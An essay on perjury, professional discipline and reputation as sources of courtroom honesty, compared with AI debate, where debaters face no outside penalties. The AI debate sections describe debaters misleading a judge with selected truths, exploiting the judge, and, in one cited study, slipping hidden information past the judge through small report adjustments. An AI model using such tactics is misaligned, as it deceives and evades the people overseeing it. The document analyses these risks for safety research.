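# Sanctions, professional discipline and reputation as sources of honesty in human advocates, and what AI debaters have instead

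## Witnesses, advocates and penalties that come from outside the verdict

In an adversarial trial, the kind held in the United States, the United Kingdom and other common-law countries, two parties each present evidence and attack the other's before a judge or jury who did not see the events in dispute. A party may win by deceiving the court, but also risks outside penalties, meaning penalties for dishonesty other than losing the verdict. Prosecutors can charge perjury, the crime of knowingly making a false statement under oath on a matter material to an official proceeding. Judges can impose fines, licensing authorities can suspend lawyers, and people who hear of the deception may not believe the person responsible again. Since 2018 AI researchers have studied AI debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do, and they have often compared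 it to a trial. The basic version of AI debate has no outside penalties. How much that matters depends on how much these penalties contribute to honesty in court.

Jeffrey Archer's libel action against the Daily Star, a British tabloid, shows that a lie can win in court and still be punished elsewhere. Archer was a best-selling novelist and deputy chairman of the Conservative Party in 1986, when the paper reported that he had slept with a prostitute, Monica Coghlan. He sued, denying that he had ever met her. In 1987 a jury awarded him £500,000, then the largest libel award on record, and the News of the World paid him another £50,000 over its own version of the story. Bindman (2009), a lawyer whom one of the newspaper's witnesses had consulted, recalled the trial in *The fragrant Archers*. Archer's barrister cross-examined the newspaper's witnesses until their accounts became inconsistent,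 and the judge summed up strongly in Archer's favour. Bindman doubted the verdict, but Archer went on to enter the House of Lords and become the Conservative candidate for Mayor of London.

In November 1999 a former friend, Ted Francis, revealed that Archer had asked him for a false alibi. Archer never used that alibi at the libel trial, as Mondaq's *Trial of Lord Archer* records, but the disclosure ended his candidacy. His former secretary revealed that he had also asked her to falsify a diary. In 2001 a jury convicted him on two counts of perjury and two of perverting the course of justice. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison and ordered him to pay £175,000 in costs, according to The Independent's *Archer's fall*, and the government considered legislation to remove his peerage. The Court of Appeal upheld the sentence in July 2002 (*Regina v Archer*). *Sex, lies and damages*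 (Verkaik, 2002) reports that Archer repaid the Daily Star £2.7 million that autumn, including costs and interest.

Archer would have had no case if he had told the truth, so the lie was worth the whole award to him. If the jury had disbelieved him in 1987, he would have received no award and probably paid the newspaper's legal bill. Prison, repayment with interest and the end of his political career came more than a decade later, through other people and other proceedings, and only after a friend and a secretary talked. Bindman thinks he nearly got away with it. The threat of prison did not stop Archer, but one case cannot show how well such penalties deter lying, because witnesses who are deterred leave no record of the lies they decided not to tell.

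### Who speaks in a trial

Archer could commit perjury because he gave evidence under oath. His barrister put the same story to the jury in questions and speeches, but could not have committed perjury by doing so, because an advocate does not testify. Trial procedure separates the people who supply facts from the people who argue about them, and each group faces different penalties.

Witnesses assert facts, and in United States federal courts they may testify only to matters within their personal knowledge, under Rule 602 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. They must first swear or affirm to tell the truth, in a form that must impress that duty on their conscience. The oath also makes prosecution for perjury possible, since perjury requires one. *§ 18.02 Oath Requirement*, a passage from a treatise on evidence, quotes the scholar John Henry Wigmore, who said the oath's purpose was to add "a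 stimulus to truthfulness."

Experts take the same oath but need no personal knowledge of the events. An engineer who did not see a car crash may estimate the cars' speed from the skid marks, and the jury hears the estimate because it could not make one itself. Because experts give opinions, their lies are harder to prove. A camera may show that the light was green when a witness swore it was red, but a prosecutor who accuses an expert of lying about an opinion has to show that the expert did not hold it.

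Under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *1.10 What is Not Evidence*, which federal judges in the western United States can use, lawyers are not witnesses and nothing they say in argument is evidence. If a lawyer's account of the facts differs from what the jurors remember, the jurors' memory controls. The professional rules published by the Minnesota Legislature also bar a lawyer at trial from claiming personal knowledge of the disputed facts or giving a personal opinion on whether a witness is credible. The lawyer should still present the client's side forcefully. According to the official comments to the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 3.3 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, the lawyer need not be impartial or vouch for the evidence, but must not let the court be misled by statements or evidence that the lawyer knows to be false.

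### Lies, careless falsehoods, misleading truths and omissions

A person can leave a court with a false belief in several ways, and the penalties treat them differently.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that experiments on AI debate have usually counted a debater as lying whenever it defended the wrong answer, whether or not it "believed" that answer. By contrast, a witness who is sincerely wrong has not committed perjury, and the ban on false statements by lawyers covers only those they know to be false.

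A careless falsehood is a false statement from someone who did not check. It is not perjury if the speaker believes it, as when a driver swears that the light was red because it usually is at that hour. Lawyers face a stricter standard when they assert something as their own knowledge, for example in an affidavit. They must know it is true, or believe it after what the comments to Rule 3.3 call a "reasonably diligent inquiry."

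A misleading truth is accurate in every word but gives a false impression. Suppose a lawyer asks a man whether he was at a certain hotel on Monday night, and he replies that he usually dines at his club on Mondays. That is true, but on that Monday he was at the hotel. A prosecutor would struggle to prove perjury, which requires a false statement. Lawyers have a wider duty. According to *II. Candor in Context*, a chapter on lawyers' dealings with courts, they may never knowingly mislead a tribunal, even with true statements.

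An omission is silence about something that would have changed the listener's mind. Much of it is legitimate, because each lawyer's job is to present one side and leave the other to the opponent. But when only one party attends a hearing, such as an application for an emergency order, no opponent can fill the gaps, so that party's lawyer must disclose the unfavourable facts too.

A person who wanted to deceive a court with the least risk would therefore leave facts out or mislead with true statements, and lie outright only when those would not work. If penalties work at all, they probably lead some people to deceive in these other ways instead of lying, so counting only lies would overstate how much honesty penalties produce.

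### When a lie pays

For someone who weighs only his own gains and losses, a lie pays when

**(p₁ − p₀) × S > q × F + R + D**

Here p₀ is the chance of winning without the lie, and p₁ is the chance of winning with it. S is the stake, or how much more winning is worth to the speaker than losing. The expected penalty is q × F, where q is the chance that a dishonest speaker is caught and punished and F is the size of the punishment. R is the expected loss of reputation, and D is the discomfort of lying. Economists call the terms on the right-hand side lying costs.

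A speaker's stake in the verdict depends on their role. Archer stood to win damages and rescue his career. A bystander who saw a car crash and knows neither driver gains almost nothing from the verdict. A lawyer has a fee, future work and some pride at stake, which may be much less than the client has at risk.

The change in the chance of winning, p₁ − p₀, already accounts for the possibility that the opponent exposes the lie before the verdict, so it can be negative. If cross-examination is likely to expose a lie, telling it will probably make the liar less credible on everything else, and a person who cares only about winning will not tell it even if no prosecutor exists. This deterrent works through the lie's effect on the verdict. It failed in 1987, when cross-examination damaged the witnesses on the other side instead.

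On the right-hand side, the expected penalty covers anything an authority can impose, from a fine to prison, including an order to hand back the winnings. For Archer, F turned out to be very large, while q must have looked small. Reputational loss requires no proof, because a judge who merely suspects that a lawyer shaded the truth can give that lawyer's next assurance less weight. This loss matters mainly to a repeat player, a person or office that appears before the same courts or opponents many times. A witness who will never enter a courtroom again has little reputation to lose there. The last term, discomfort, doesn't depend on discovery, since a guilty conscience troubles even a liar who is certain to escape. The oath is supposed to act on this term.

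The inequality describes people who calculate whether to lie. Some witnesses would not lie for any sum, which amounts to a D too large for any stake to outweigh, and others lie on impulse or out of loyalty without estimating anything. The inequality still helps separate explanations of honesty, because any one of its terms may keep a witness honest, and we can't tell which from the verdict alone.

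### AI debate

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way of training AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge unaided. Two debaters, which can be copies of one model, each answer a question and then take turns making a limited number of short statements. The judge, either a person or a model trained to predict what a person would decide, reads the exchange and picks the winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts the debaters to win more often. The verdict is their only training signal in this design, and nobody checks afterwards whether the winner's statements were true.

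The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph that only the debaters can see. One debater truthfully says that it shows a cat and points to a green eye. The other, who has claimed that it shows a dog, must explain away the green and calls it a blade of grass. Grass would continue above and below that spot, so the liar has to invent something else, and the argument narrows to a single pixel that the honest debater can reveal. If the hypothesis holds, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues support the hypothesis with an analogy to complexity theory. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes later experiments as promising, but says that debaters' exploitation of the judge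 is still an open problem.

The hypothesis is that a capable opponent makes p₁ − p₀ zero or negative. The basic design depends heavily on this because it puts almost nothing on the right-hand side of the inequality. No authority prosecutes or suspends a debater. Irving and colleagues treat each debate as an independent game, and argue that remembering past debates would not change the best strategy in a contest where one side's gain is the other's loss, so reputation has no effect. They also suggest that humans may be inclined to tell the truth in ways that AI agents would not be. They propose telling the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the opponent exposes, but the punishment is losing the verdict, so it lowers p₁ and adds nothing to the right-hand side.

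The discomfort term may not be exactly zero in practice. Developers commonly train language models to be helpful and honest before any debate, and *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) suggests this partly explains why the AI advisers in its experiments argued so poorly for wrong answers. This training may leave some inclination to honesty, but there is no reason to expect it to survive further training on verdicts in cases where a lie would win.

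An AI debater also does the work of witness, expert and lawyer at once. It reports what is in a document or picture that the judge cannot see, draws conclusions that the judge lacks the knowledge to check, and argues whatever points will win, all in one stream of text. A trial judge can tell jurors to disregard a lawyer's version of the facts and rely on the testimony, but an AI debater's argument and testimony may be the same sentence. Designers can partly restore the separation between the two. In the photograph game, the revealed pixel is always genuine, much like an exhibit in court, and Irving and colleagues accept that debate works only if material revealed in this way cannot be a lie. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a short public summary of the proposal, acknowledges that everything else the debaters say could be false.

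Misleading truths and omissions are a further difficulty because they give an opponent no false statement to refute. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study a mathematical model in which one debater reports a probability for each step of a computation and the other may challenge any report. The judge checks only a challenged report, and only to within a tolerance. A debater can therefore adjust its reports slightly, still win often enough, and use the adjustments to convey information about something the judge never asked about. The amount of information conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues measure this information but do not test whether anyone comes to believe something false, so the result does not demonstrate deception. But it shows that a debater rewarded only for the verdict can win with accurate statements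 and still choose among them for some other purpose.

Researchers have looked to courts for encouragement and design ideas. Irving and colleagues call existing adversarial debates between humans "a useful analogy" and single out legal argument, in which specialists explain their case to laypeople. *Parallels Between AI Safety by Debate and Evidence Law*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes borrowing the rules of evidence, either by training debaters not to make certain kinds of argument or by having a mediator screen those arguments out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* likens debaters to the "zealous advocate" of common-law courts and reviews criticisms of those courts, including unequal skill and resources, ambush tactics and the expense of long trials. Its comparison leaves out perjury and professional discipline.

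AI debate has an advantage over courts in how sides are chosen. A lawyer must argue for the client, whereas debaters in the original proposal choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so neither has to defend a falsehood. Courts may need outside penalties partly because they require some advocates to argue the losing side. However, many debate experiments also assign sides, and a debater that chooses freely will still choose a false answer if it is easier to convince the judge of that answer than of the true one.

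If courts work partly because of outside penalties, their record is weaker evidence for AI debate, which has none. Courtroom honesty could come from fear of punishment and disgrace, from conscience, or from the likelihood that a prepared opponent will expose a lie before the verdict. Only the last of these is part of the basic design of AI debate. Evidence that perjury prosecutions are rare would therefore not be enough to justify the comparison with courts, because witnesses might be telling the truth out of conscience, and a debater trained only to win may have none.

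## Perjury: the crime of lying under oath

Punishment for perjury is the most serious outside penalty that most witnesses face. The maximum sentence is five years in prison in most US federal cases and seven years in England and Wales. The offence is narrow, because a prosecutor must prove what the witness believed, and true but misleading answers are not perjury under US federal law. Judges have worried that harsher rules would frighten honest people away from court.

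### What a prosecutor must prove

In the U.S. Code, *Perjury generally* (section 1621) applies to any oath that federal law authorises, including oaths before congressional committees. *False declarations before grand jury or court* (section 1623), which dates from 1970, applies only to courts, grand juries (panels that decide whether to charge a suspect) and proceedings connected with them. Both statutes also cover written declarations signed under penalty of perjury. In England and Wales, the *Perjury Act 1911* covers sworn witnesses and interpreters in judicial proceedings.

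Suppose a witness to a car crash saw a green light and swears that it was red. Her statement meets all four elements of perjury: she made it under oath, it is false, she knows it is false, and it is material, because the colour of the light could affect the decision about who caused the crash. A lie about what she ate for breakfast would not be perjury unless her breakfast mattered to the case. Under the 1911 Act, the judge decides whether a statement was material, as a question of law.

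The statutes require slightly different states of mind. Section 1621 punishes someone who "willfully" states what he "does not believe to be true," and the 1911 Act has similar wording. Read literally, this covers a witness who has no idea what colour the light was and swears that it was red. Section 1623 requires only that the witness acted knowingly, which the Congressional Research Service (2014) describes as a less demanding standard than willfulness.

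Both federal statutes set a maximum sentence of five years, except that section 1623 allows ten for lies to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which rules on secret surveillance requests. Usually only the government appears before that court, so no opponent is present to expose a lie. In both countries, anyone who persuades another person to commit perjury faces the same maximum as an ordinary perjurer.

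### One witness's word against another's

The 1911 Act forbids a conviction that rests solely on one witness's evidence that a statement was false. Without this corroboration rule, any trial in which two people contradicted each other could lead to one of them being tried for perjury on the other's word alone. Under a similar limit, the two-witness rule, prosecutors using section 1621 need two witnesses to the falsehood, or one witness and independent evidence that supports that witness's account.

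The rule protects honest witnesses from a single accuser, but it also protects anyone who lies about a private conversation. An English jury could not have convicted Jeffrey Archer of perjury if his friend Ted Francis had been the only source of evidence against him. Congress left the rule out of section 1623, which allows a conviction on any evidence that proves the case beyond reasonable doubt.

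Section 1623 also makes it easier to convict people who change their story. The Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases Sample Indictment 18 USC 1623* describes a fictional witness, Richard Roe, who swears on one occasion that he never received a loan from John Doe and on another that he did. At least one answer must be false, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove which, as long as both answers were material and Roe gave both within the limitation period, the time allowed for bringing charges. Roe has a defence if he believed each answer when he gave it. He might have thought the money was a gift, for example, and learned later that Doe expected it back.

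Section 1623 gives a witness who regrets a lie some reason to correct it. Admitting the falsehood in the same continuous proceeding can bar a prosecution if the lie has not yet substantially affected the proceeding, or if it has not become obvious that the lie has been or will be exposed. Although the text joins these conditions with "or," most federal appeals courts have required both. Neither section 1621 nor the 1911 Act has such a defence.

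### Samuel Bronston's Swiss bank accounts

Samuel Bronston produced epic films, including *El Cid*, through a company that held 37 bank accounts in five countries in 1962. The company sought an arrangement with its creditors in 1964, and in 1966 a creditor's lawyer questioned Bronston under oath about the company's assets. The lawyer asked whether Bronston had any accounts in Swiss banks, and he said no. The lawyer then asked, "Have you ever?" Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich."

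That reply was true, but Bronston had also held a personal account in Geneva from 1959 to 1964, and over $100,000 in checks had passed through it. The lawyer did not notice that Bronston had answered a question about himself with a fact about his company, and went on to ask about accounts in other people's names.

A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and the judge sentenced him to six months' probation and a $2,000 fine. In *United States v. Bronston* (1971), the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit upheld the conviction by two votes to one. The majority called his answer "a lie by negative implication." They pointed out that in a search for a bankrupt company's assets, the witnesses may be the only people who know the truth, so a half-truth can mislead the questioner. Judge Lumbard, dissenting, imagined that Bronston had answered instead that his daughter went to school in Switzerland.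 If true, that would also have failed to answer the question, and Lumbard thought it plainly could not be perjury.

In 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court sided with Lumbard and unanimously reversed the conviction. The justices accepted that Bronston's answer implied he had never had a personal account, and that he may have intended the lawyer to conclude this. But section 1621 punishes witnesses for stating what they do not believe. Bronston believed his answer, and the statute did not cover true statements that imply something false.

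The justices also had practical reasons. Honest witnesses under pressure often give answers that do not quite fit the question, and a jury that had to guess why might convict some of them. A lawyer who noticed that Bronston had not answered the question could have asked him directly whether he had ever held a personal account. Bronston would then have had to disclose it, lie outright or refuse to answer.

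This solution works only if the questioner notices the evasion, and Bronston's questioner did not. The Second Circuit had the stronger argument on that point, because a misleading answer does its harm when nobody follows it up. But a crime of misleading by implication would be hard to define, and a witness could never be sure which true answers were safe.

In a footnote, the Court explained why fraud law is stricter than perjury law about true statements that create a false impression. A fraudster chooses which facts to present and how to arrange them, whereas a witness answers someone else's questions. An AI debater is more like the fraudster because it composes its own statements, so the Court's reason for leniency would not apply to a debater that misled the judge with carefully selected truths.

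### Why witnesses cannot be sued for damages

Perjurers go to prison only if a prosecutor is willing to bring charges. Letting victims of false testimony sue the witness would make punishment more likely, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that option in *Briscoe v. LaHue* (1983). The evidence that convicted Briscoe of burglary included a partial thumbprint. LaHue, a police officer, testified that Briscoe was one of no more than 50 to 100 people in Bloomington, Indiana, who could have left it. According to Briscoe, the FBI and the state police considered the print too incomplete to be of value. An Indiana court later set the conviction aside for lack of evidence, and Briscoe sued LaHue for $100,000 under a federal civil rights statute.

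The Supreme Court assumed for the sake of argument that the testimony was perjured, but ruled by six votes to three that LaHue was immune. Witnesses had been immune from such suits for centuries under the common law. The Court kept this protection because people who feared a lawsuit might not come forward, and those who did testify might shade their evidence in favour of whoever was likely to sue, for example by exaggerating their uncertainty. A bystander who was fairly sure that he recognised a robber could say that he was not sure, and no one could prove otherwise.

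The convicted men argued that police officers should be an exception because they have a professional interest in convictions, jurors tend to trust them, and prosecutors who work with them every day are unlikely to charge them with perjury. The Court conceded that these points had "some force," but decided that immunity should depend on what a person does in court, and an officer on the stand does what any witness does. It also expected that many convicted defendants would otherwise sue out of resentment, since officers testify in scores of cases a year. LaHue and other officers could still be prosecuted for perjury.

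The case shows why heavier penalties do not always produce more honesty. A penalty encourages honesty only to the extent that liars are more likely than honest witnesses to suffer it. Anyone who loses a trial might sue the other side's witnesses, so truthful witnesses would face a good share of the lawsuits. Perjury prosecutions distinguish liars from honest witnesses better, because a prosecutor screens each case and a jury must be sure of guilt, but these safeguards also let many liars escape.

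### Longer sentences for defendants who lie

Federal judges can punish convicted defendants for lying at their own trials without a perjury charge. In 1988 Sharon Dunnigan made at least one trip from West Virginia to Cleveland with a cocaine dealer. At her trial for conspiracy to distribute the drug, five prosecution witnesses described her part in the business. Dunnigan, the only defence witness, denied any part in it, including a sale to Edward Dickerson. The prosecution then called Dickerson, who testified that he had bought crack cocaine from her while law enforcement officers monitored the deal. The jury convicted her.

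The federal Sentencing Guidelines assign each crime an offence level, which sets a range of prison terms. The judge found that Dunnigan had lied on the stand and raised her level from 22 to 24. For someone with her record, the bottom of the range rose from 41 months to 51, and she received 51.

An appeals court held that increasing a defendant's sentence for perjury at trial was unconstitutional, fearing that every defendant who testified and lost would get a longer sentence. In *United States v. Dunnigan* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The justices noted that a conviction does not prove the defendant lied, because a defendant may be confused, or may truthfully describe acts that the jury does not accept as self-defence. If the defendant objects to the increase, the judge must therefore review the evidence and make findings that cover every element of perjury. The judge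 need only find perjury more likely than not, a lower standard than a jury would apply. According to the Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases Sentencing Issues*, prosecutors should ask for the increase when perjury occurs at trial.

This makes punishment much more likely for a defendant whose lie fails, but it has no effect on one whose lie succeeds, because an acquitted defendant has no sentence to increase. For example, a defendant might face 41 months in prison and be certain of conviction if she stays silent. If a lie has a probability p of winning an acquittal, and the judge punishes every failed lie with ten extra months, she can expect to serve (1 − p) × 51 months if she lies. That is less than 41 months whenever p is above about 0.2, leaving aside her conscience and any later prosecution for perjury.

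### How much false testimony comes to light

Nobody knows how often witnesses lie, because a successful lie looks like honest testimony. Some of the best evidence comes from the National Registry of Exonerations, which collects cases of people who were convicted of crimes in the United States and later cleared. Its *2024 Annual Report* lists perjury or another false accusation as a factor in 106 of the year's exonerations, or 72%. Misleading forensic evidence contributed to 42 and false confessions to 22.

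The registry had recorded 97 exonerations for 2025 by April 2026, according to its report for that year, quoted in Levy's *National Registry of Exonerations* (2026). A further extract, in Levy's *April 29; National Registry* (2026), lists perjury by an official in 30 of the 2025 cases and the knowing use of perjured testimony in 10. The two groups may overlap.

Sherman Townsend's case illustrates these numbers. A man in his Minneapolis neighbourhood, who seemed to be a bystander with nothing to gain, told police he was certain he had seen Townsend running from a home invasion, and a court convicted Townsend in 1998. The two later met in prison, where the man admitted that he had committed the crime himself and had named Townsend to confuse the police. Townsend left prison in 2007 and received a full pardon in 2025.

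The 72% figure covers only exonerations, a small and unusual set of cases in which someone kept investigating and found proof, so it isn't the rate of perjury in all trials or even in all wrongful convictions. Exonerations also exclude false testimony that helped a guilty person go free, and all lies in civil trials like Archer's. The registry's category includes false accusations as well as perjury, so some of the lies may have been told to police and never repeated under oath. The figures do show that false accusations can survive the adversarial process and send innocent people to prison, sometimes for decades.

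Delay also weakens the threat of punishment. Raymond Gaines was convicted of murder in Massachusetts in 1976, and a court vacated his convictions in 2022, partly because two prosecution witnesses had recanted. Federal prosecutors usually have only five years to bring a perjury charge, so the deadline for charging a comparable lie in federal court would have passed long before. Section 1623 does not protect a witness who corrects false testimony after the trial ends, so during those five years the fear of a perjury charge may keep the witness silent.

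Counts of perjury prosecutions don't show how often witnesses lie. A low number could mean that witnesses rarely lie, or that they often lie and prosecutors rarely charge them. The counts also leave out people like Dunnigan, whom a judge punished for perjury without a perjury charge. Surveys of judges and lawyers miss witnesses who lie well enough to avoid suspicion, because respondents can only report how many they suspect of lying.

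### Whether an oath works without the threat

A witness under oath has promised to tell the truth and can be prosecuted for lying, so courtroom testimony cannot show whether the promise or the threat has more influence on honesty. Researchers can separate the two in experiments by asking people to take an oath when lying carries no legal penalty.

Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues (2019), in *Truth Telling Under Oath*, let participants lie for varying amounts of money, but first asked some of them to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth. The oath cut lying by about half when the experimenters reminded participants that "a lie is a lie," and had a weaker effect when the instructions were neutral. Participants who had signed also took longer to decide whether to lie, which suggests that the oath made them think about the choice.

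*Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared the wordings of 21 oaths in a much larger experiment. It involved 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States, who took one of the oaths or none and played an online game in which players could keep more money by under-reporting their income for tax. Ten of the oaths increased tax compliance by a statistically significant amount, between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best of them nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople correctly predicted which oaths would work best.

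An oath can therefore make some people more honest even when nobody will punish them for lying, presumably by making lying more uncomfortable. However, about half the dishonesty remained in the most favourable conditions of both experiments, and the participants were playing for small sums. A defendant who hopes to avoid prison has a far stronger motive to lie. A courtroom oath might work better than these did because the witness takes it in public and in front of the people the testimony will affect, but it might work less well because it is compulsory and routine.

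## What a lawyer may and may not tell a court

Lawyers do not testify, so professional rules, rather than the law of perjury, govern their questions and speeches. Most American states base their rules on the Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which the American Bar Association (ABA), a national association of lawyers, adopted in 1983. The ABA cannot discipline anyone, but state courts adopt their own versions of the rules, often with changes, and can suspend or disbar lawyers who break them. A lawyer who follows the rules will not lie to a judge, but may still lead a jury to a conclusion the lawyer knows is false.

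### The Model Rules

Rule 3.1 forbids frivolous claims and defences. It excludes very little, because a claim can be weak without being frivolous. According to LawShelf, which offers online law courses, a lawyer may bring a claim before fully substantiating the facts, or one she expects to lose. Criminal defence lawyers have even more freedom. If a client has privately confessed, his lawyer may still make the prosecution prove every element of the crime.

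Rule 3.3 sets out the duty of candor, a lawyer's duty not to deceive the court. *Family Advocate*, an ABA magazine, explains that lawyers must not knowingly make a false statement of fact or law to a court, or fail to correct a false statement of material fact or law that they made earlier. Since 2002 the ban on false statements has covered trivial ones too, according to *Candor in Context*. A lawyer who overslept and tells the judge that traffic made them late breaks the rule, whereas a witness commits perjury only by lying about something material.

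The same rule requires lawyers to tell the judge about binding legal authority that directly contradicts their client's position, if the opposing lawyer has not done so. Suppose the state's highest court rejected a lawyer's argument last year. She must cite the decision, but she can then argue that it was wrong or that her case is different. According to the official comments from the Nebraska Judicial Branch, she need not give a disinterested account of the law.

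Rule 3.3 also forbids a lawyer to offer evidence she knows is false. If she only suspects it is false, she may refuse to use it, unless it is a criminal defendant's own testimony. If she later learns that material evidence she presented was false, she has to remedy this. According to the State Bar of Michigan, she tells the client what the rules require, looks for a way to correct the record, and warns him that she may have to withdraw and tell the court why.

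These duties depend on what the lawyer knows. A court can infer knowledge from the circumstances, but a strong suspicion is not enough. A lawyer can therefore sometimes avoid a duty by not asking her client what happened. Some places also limit the duties to protect confidentiality. According to the D.C. Bar, lawyers in Washington, D.C., need not correct their own earlier false statements if doing so would reveal a client's confidential information.

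Rule 3.4(e) bars lawyers at trial from vouching for facts or witnesses, giving a personal opinion on whether a defendant is guilty, or mentioning matters that admissible evidence will not support. A lawyer may tell jurors that the evidence leaves room for doubt, but not that she knows the defendant and he would never steal. Jurors might believe the second claim because they like her, and the other side could not cross-examine her.

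Under Rule 3.7, a lawyer who is likely to be a necessary witness normally cannot also argue the case at trial. Exceptions cover testimony about undisputed matters or legal fees, and cases in which losing the lawyer would cause the client substantial hardship. Without this rule, jurors might not know whether a lawyer's remark was testimony or argument about testimony.

Barristers, the specialist advocates of England and Wales, work under a broader ban. The Bar Standards Board's *BSB Handbook* forbids them to mislead the court "knowingly or recklessly," and their duty to the court overrides their duty to the client. The Board's guidance defines recklessness as not caring whether something is true. A barrister who assures a judge that her client has paid a debt, without having asked him, may therefore break the rule even if she doesn't know the debt is unpaid. If she misleads the court by accident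 and realises it before the case ends, she must correct the mistake.

### Misleading a jury with the truth

A lawyer may usually keep quiet about facts that hurt her client and leave the other side to find them. She may also cross-examine a witness who is telling the truth. Suppose a woman testifies that she saw the defendant run out of a shop at night, and the defendant has told his lawyer that this is true. The lawyer may still ask how far away the woman was standing, how dark it was and whether she was wearing her glasses. The woman can answer every question honestly and still look unreliable. The lawyer may then ask the jury to conclude that the identification is too weak to trust.

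These tactics are hard to reconcile with the duty not to mislead a court, even with true statements. In practice, American lawyers apply that duty mainly to their own statements and have much more freedom with what witnesses say.

The State Bar of Michigan's ethics opinion *CI-1164* (1987) shows how far this freedom goes. A man charged with armed robbery admitted to his lawyer that he had done it. He had knocked the victim unconscious and taken his watch, and the victim later gave the wrong time for the robbery. The robber really had been with friends at the time the victim gave, and his lawyer asked whether he could call them as witnesses.

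The ethics committee said that the lawyer could present the alibi, because the friends would tell the truth and a defence lawyer has no duty to correct the prosecution's mistakes. "One cannot suborn the truth," the committee wrote. It added that the alibi might still be a poor tactic, because a jury might ignore it if the victim confidently identified the robber.

The committee contrasted this with an earlier case in which police had found tyre marks at a crime scene. After being charged, the defendant altered the treads on his car's tyres, which misled a defence expert. The lawyer could not present the expert's opinion, even though the expert sincerely believed it, because it rested on evidence the client had tampered with.

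In both cases, an honest witness would have helped a guilty man by supporting a false conclusion. The committee allowed the alibi because nobody had fabricated any evidence, but the distinction is not perfectly clear, since the robber had caused the victim's mistake by knocking him out. The committee also reasoned that defendants would stop confiding in their lawyers if confessing meant losing an otherwise proper defence.

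An English barrister could not have called the friends. If a client confesses but pleads not guilty, the barrister may test the prosecution's evidence and argue that it does not prove guilt, but putting forward an alibi would count as misleading the court. English criminal trials are adversarial too, so adversarial argument does not seem to require as much freedom as the Michigan committee allowed.

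### When the other side is absent

Rule 3.3(d) sets a stricter duty for hearings that only one side attends, known as ex parte proceedings. The lawyer must tell the judge every material fact she knows that the judge needs for an informed decision. Suppose she asks for an emergency order to stop her client's business partner from withdrawing money, and she knows that her client agreed in writing to the withdrawals. At an ordinary hearing she could leave the partner's lawyer to produce the agreement, but at an ex parte hearing she must mention it herself. As the ABA chapter *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains, the judge there is "wholly dependent" on the one lawyer present.

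The drafters seem to have relied on opponents to bring out harmful facts, and to have required the lawyer to disclose them only when no opponent could. The duty to cite adverse law fits this pattern, because it applies only if the opposing lawyer has not already cited that law. In England, the Bar Standards Board says the equivalent duty is particularly important when the other side has no lawyer. AI researchers have a setup called consultancy that is much like an ex parte hearing, in which one AI adviser argues to the judge with no opponent.

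Other rules fit less well. A lawyer may not lie to a court even when a well-prepared opponent is certain to expose the lie. Model Rule 3.8 also requires prosecutors to give the defence any evidence they know of that tends to show innocence, even though a defence lawyer is there to argue the other side. The police gathered the evidence, and the defence may have no way of finding it. This suggests that the duty to disclose depends on whether an opponent can discover and present the missing facts, and that the presence of an opponent is only a rough guide to this.

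States differ on when the ex parte rule applies. According to Bahn's *When Is Disclosure of 'Bad Facts' Required?*, New Jersey limits it to emergency applications made without notice to the other party, while Idaho, Massachusetts and Connecticut apply it whenever only one side is present. An advice column from The Legal Ethics Project raises a case that seems to fall outside both definitions. A defendant receives notice of an immediate hearing and hires a lawyer, who arrives knowing nothing about the dispute. That lawyer can speak for the defendant but cannot supply the missing facts, so the judge depends on the opposing lawyer almost as much as if only that side had appeared.

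Even at a true ex parte hearing, Texas's version of the rule, published by the University of Houston Law Center as *Rule 3.03 Candor Toward the Tribunal*, requires disclosure only of unprivileged facts. Lawyers can therefore withhold from the judge some of what clients have told them in confidence.

### The client who plans to lie

In 1966 Monroe Freedman, an American law professor, gave a lecture on what defence lawyers should do about clients who intend to commit perjury. Freedman (2008), in *Getting Honest About Client Perjury*, recalls that three federal judges, including the future Chief Justice Warren Burger, then began proceedings to disbar him for his opinions. The charges were dismissed four months later.

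Freedman's problem arises because a defence lawyer has to learn everything that could help her client, keep his confidences, and be candid with the court. Suppose a client admits to her that he committed the crime but insists on testifying that he was at home. She can expose him, which breaks his confidence, or present testimony that she knows is false. She could have avoided the choice by never asking what happened, but then she might have missed something that would have helped him.

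Freedman would give up candor. *Monroe Freedman's Solution to the Criminal Defense Lawyer's Trilemma Is Wrong*, an essay by his critic Gillers, describes his answer in detail. The lawyer should first try hard to talk the client out of lying, and may withdraw if that would not harm the client's case. If neither works, she should question him in the ordinary way and may rely on his testimony in her closing speech, but she must not help him rehearse the lie. Freedman would also let her present false testimony from the defendant's spouse, partner or parent.

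He argues that if lawyers had to expose such lies, clients would hide facts from them and lawyers would avoid asking questions. Perjury might even increase, because a lawyer cannot discourage a lie she does not know about.

Gillers replies that clients who hide the truth from their lawyers do so at their own risk, and that lawyers who choose ignorance deserve to be disciplined. He considers it "akin to blackmail" to let lawyers assist perjury so that they will do the rest of their job properly. He also finds the limits of Freedman's proposal hard to defend. Under it, a lawyer could present perjured testimony for a client facing a $250 fine, but not for a parent fighting to keep her parental rights, and apparently could not introduce a forged document for anyone.

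Gillers points out a difficulty with his own position. If a lawyer refuses to let a defendant testify because she "knows" he will lie, the defendant might tell the judge that she is mistaken. The judge then has to either take the lawyer's word that he would lie, or ask for her reasons and probably hear confidential information.

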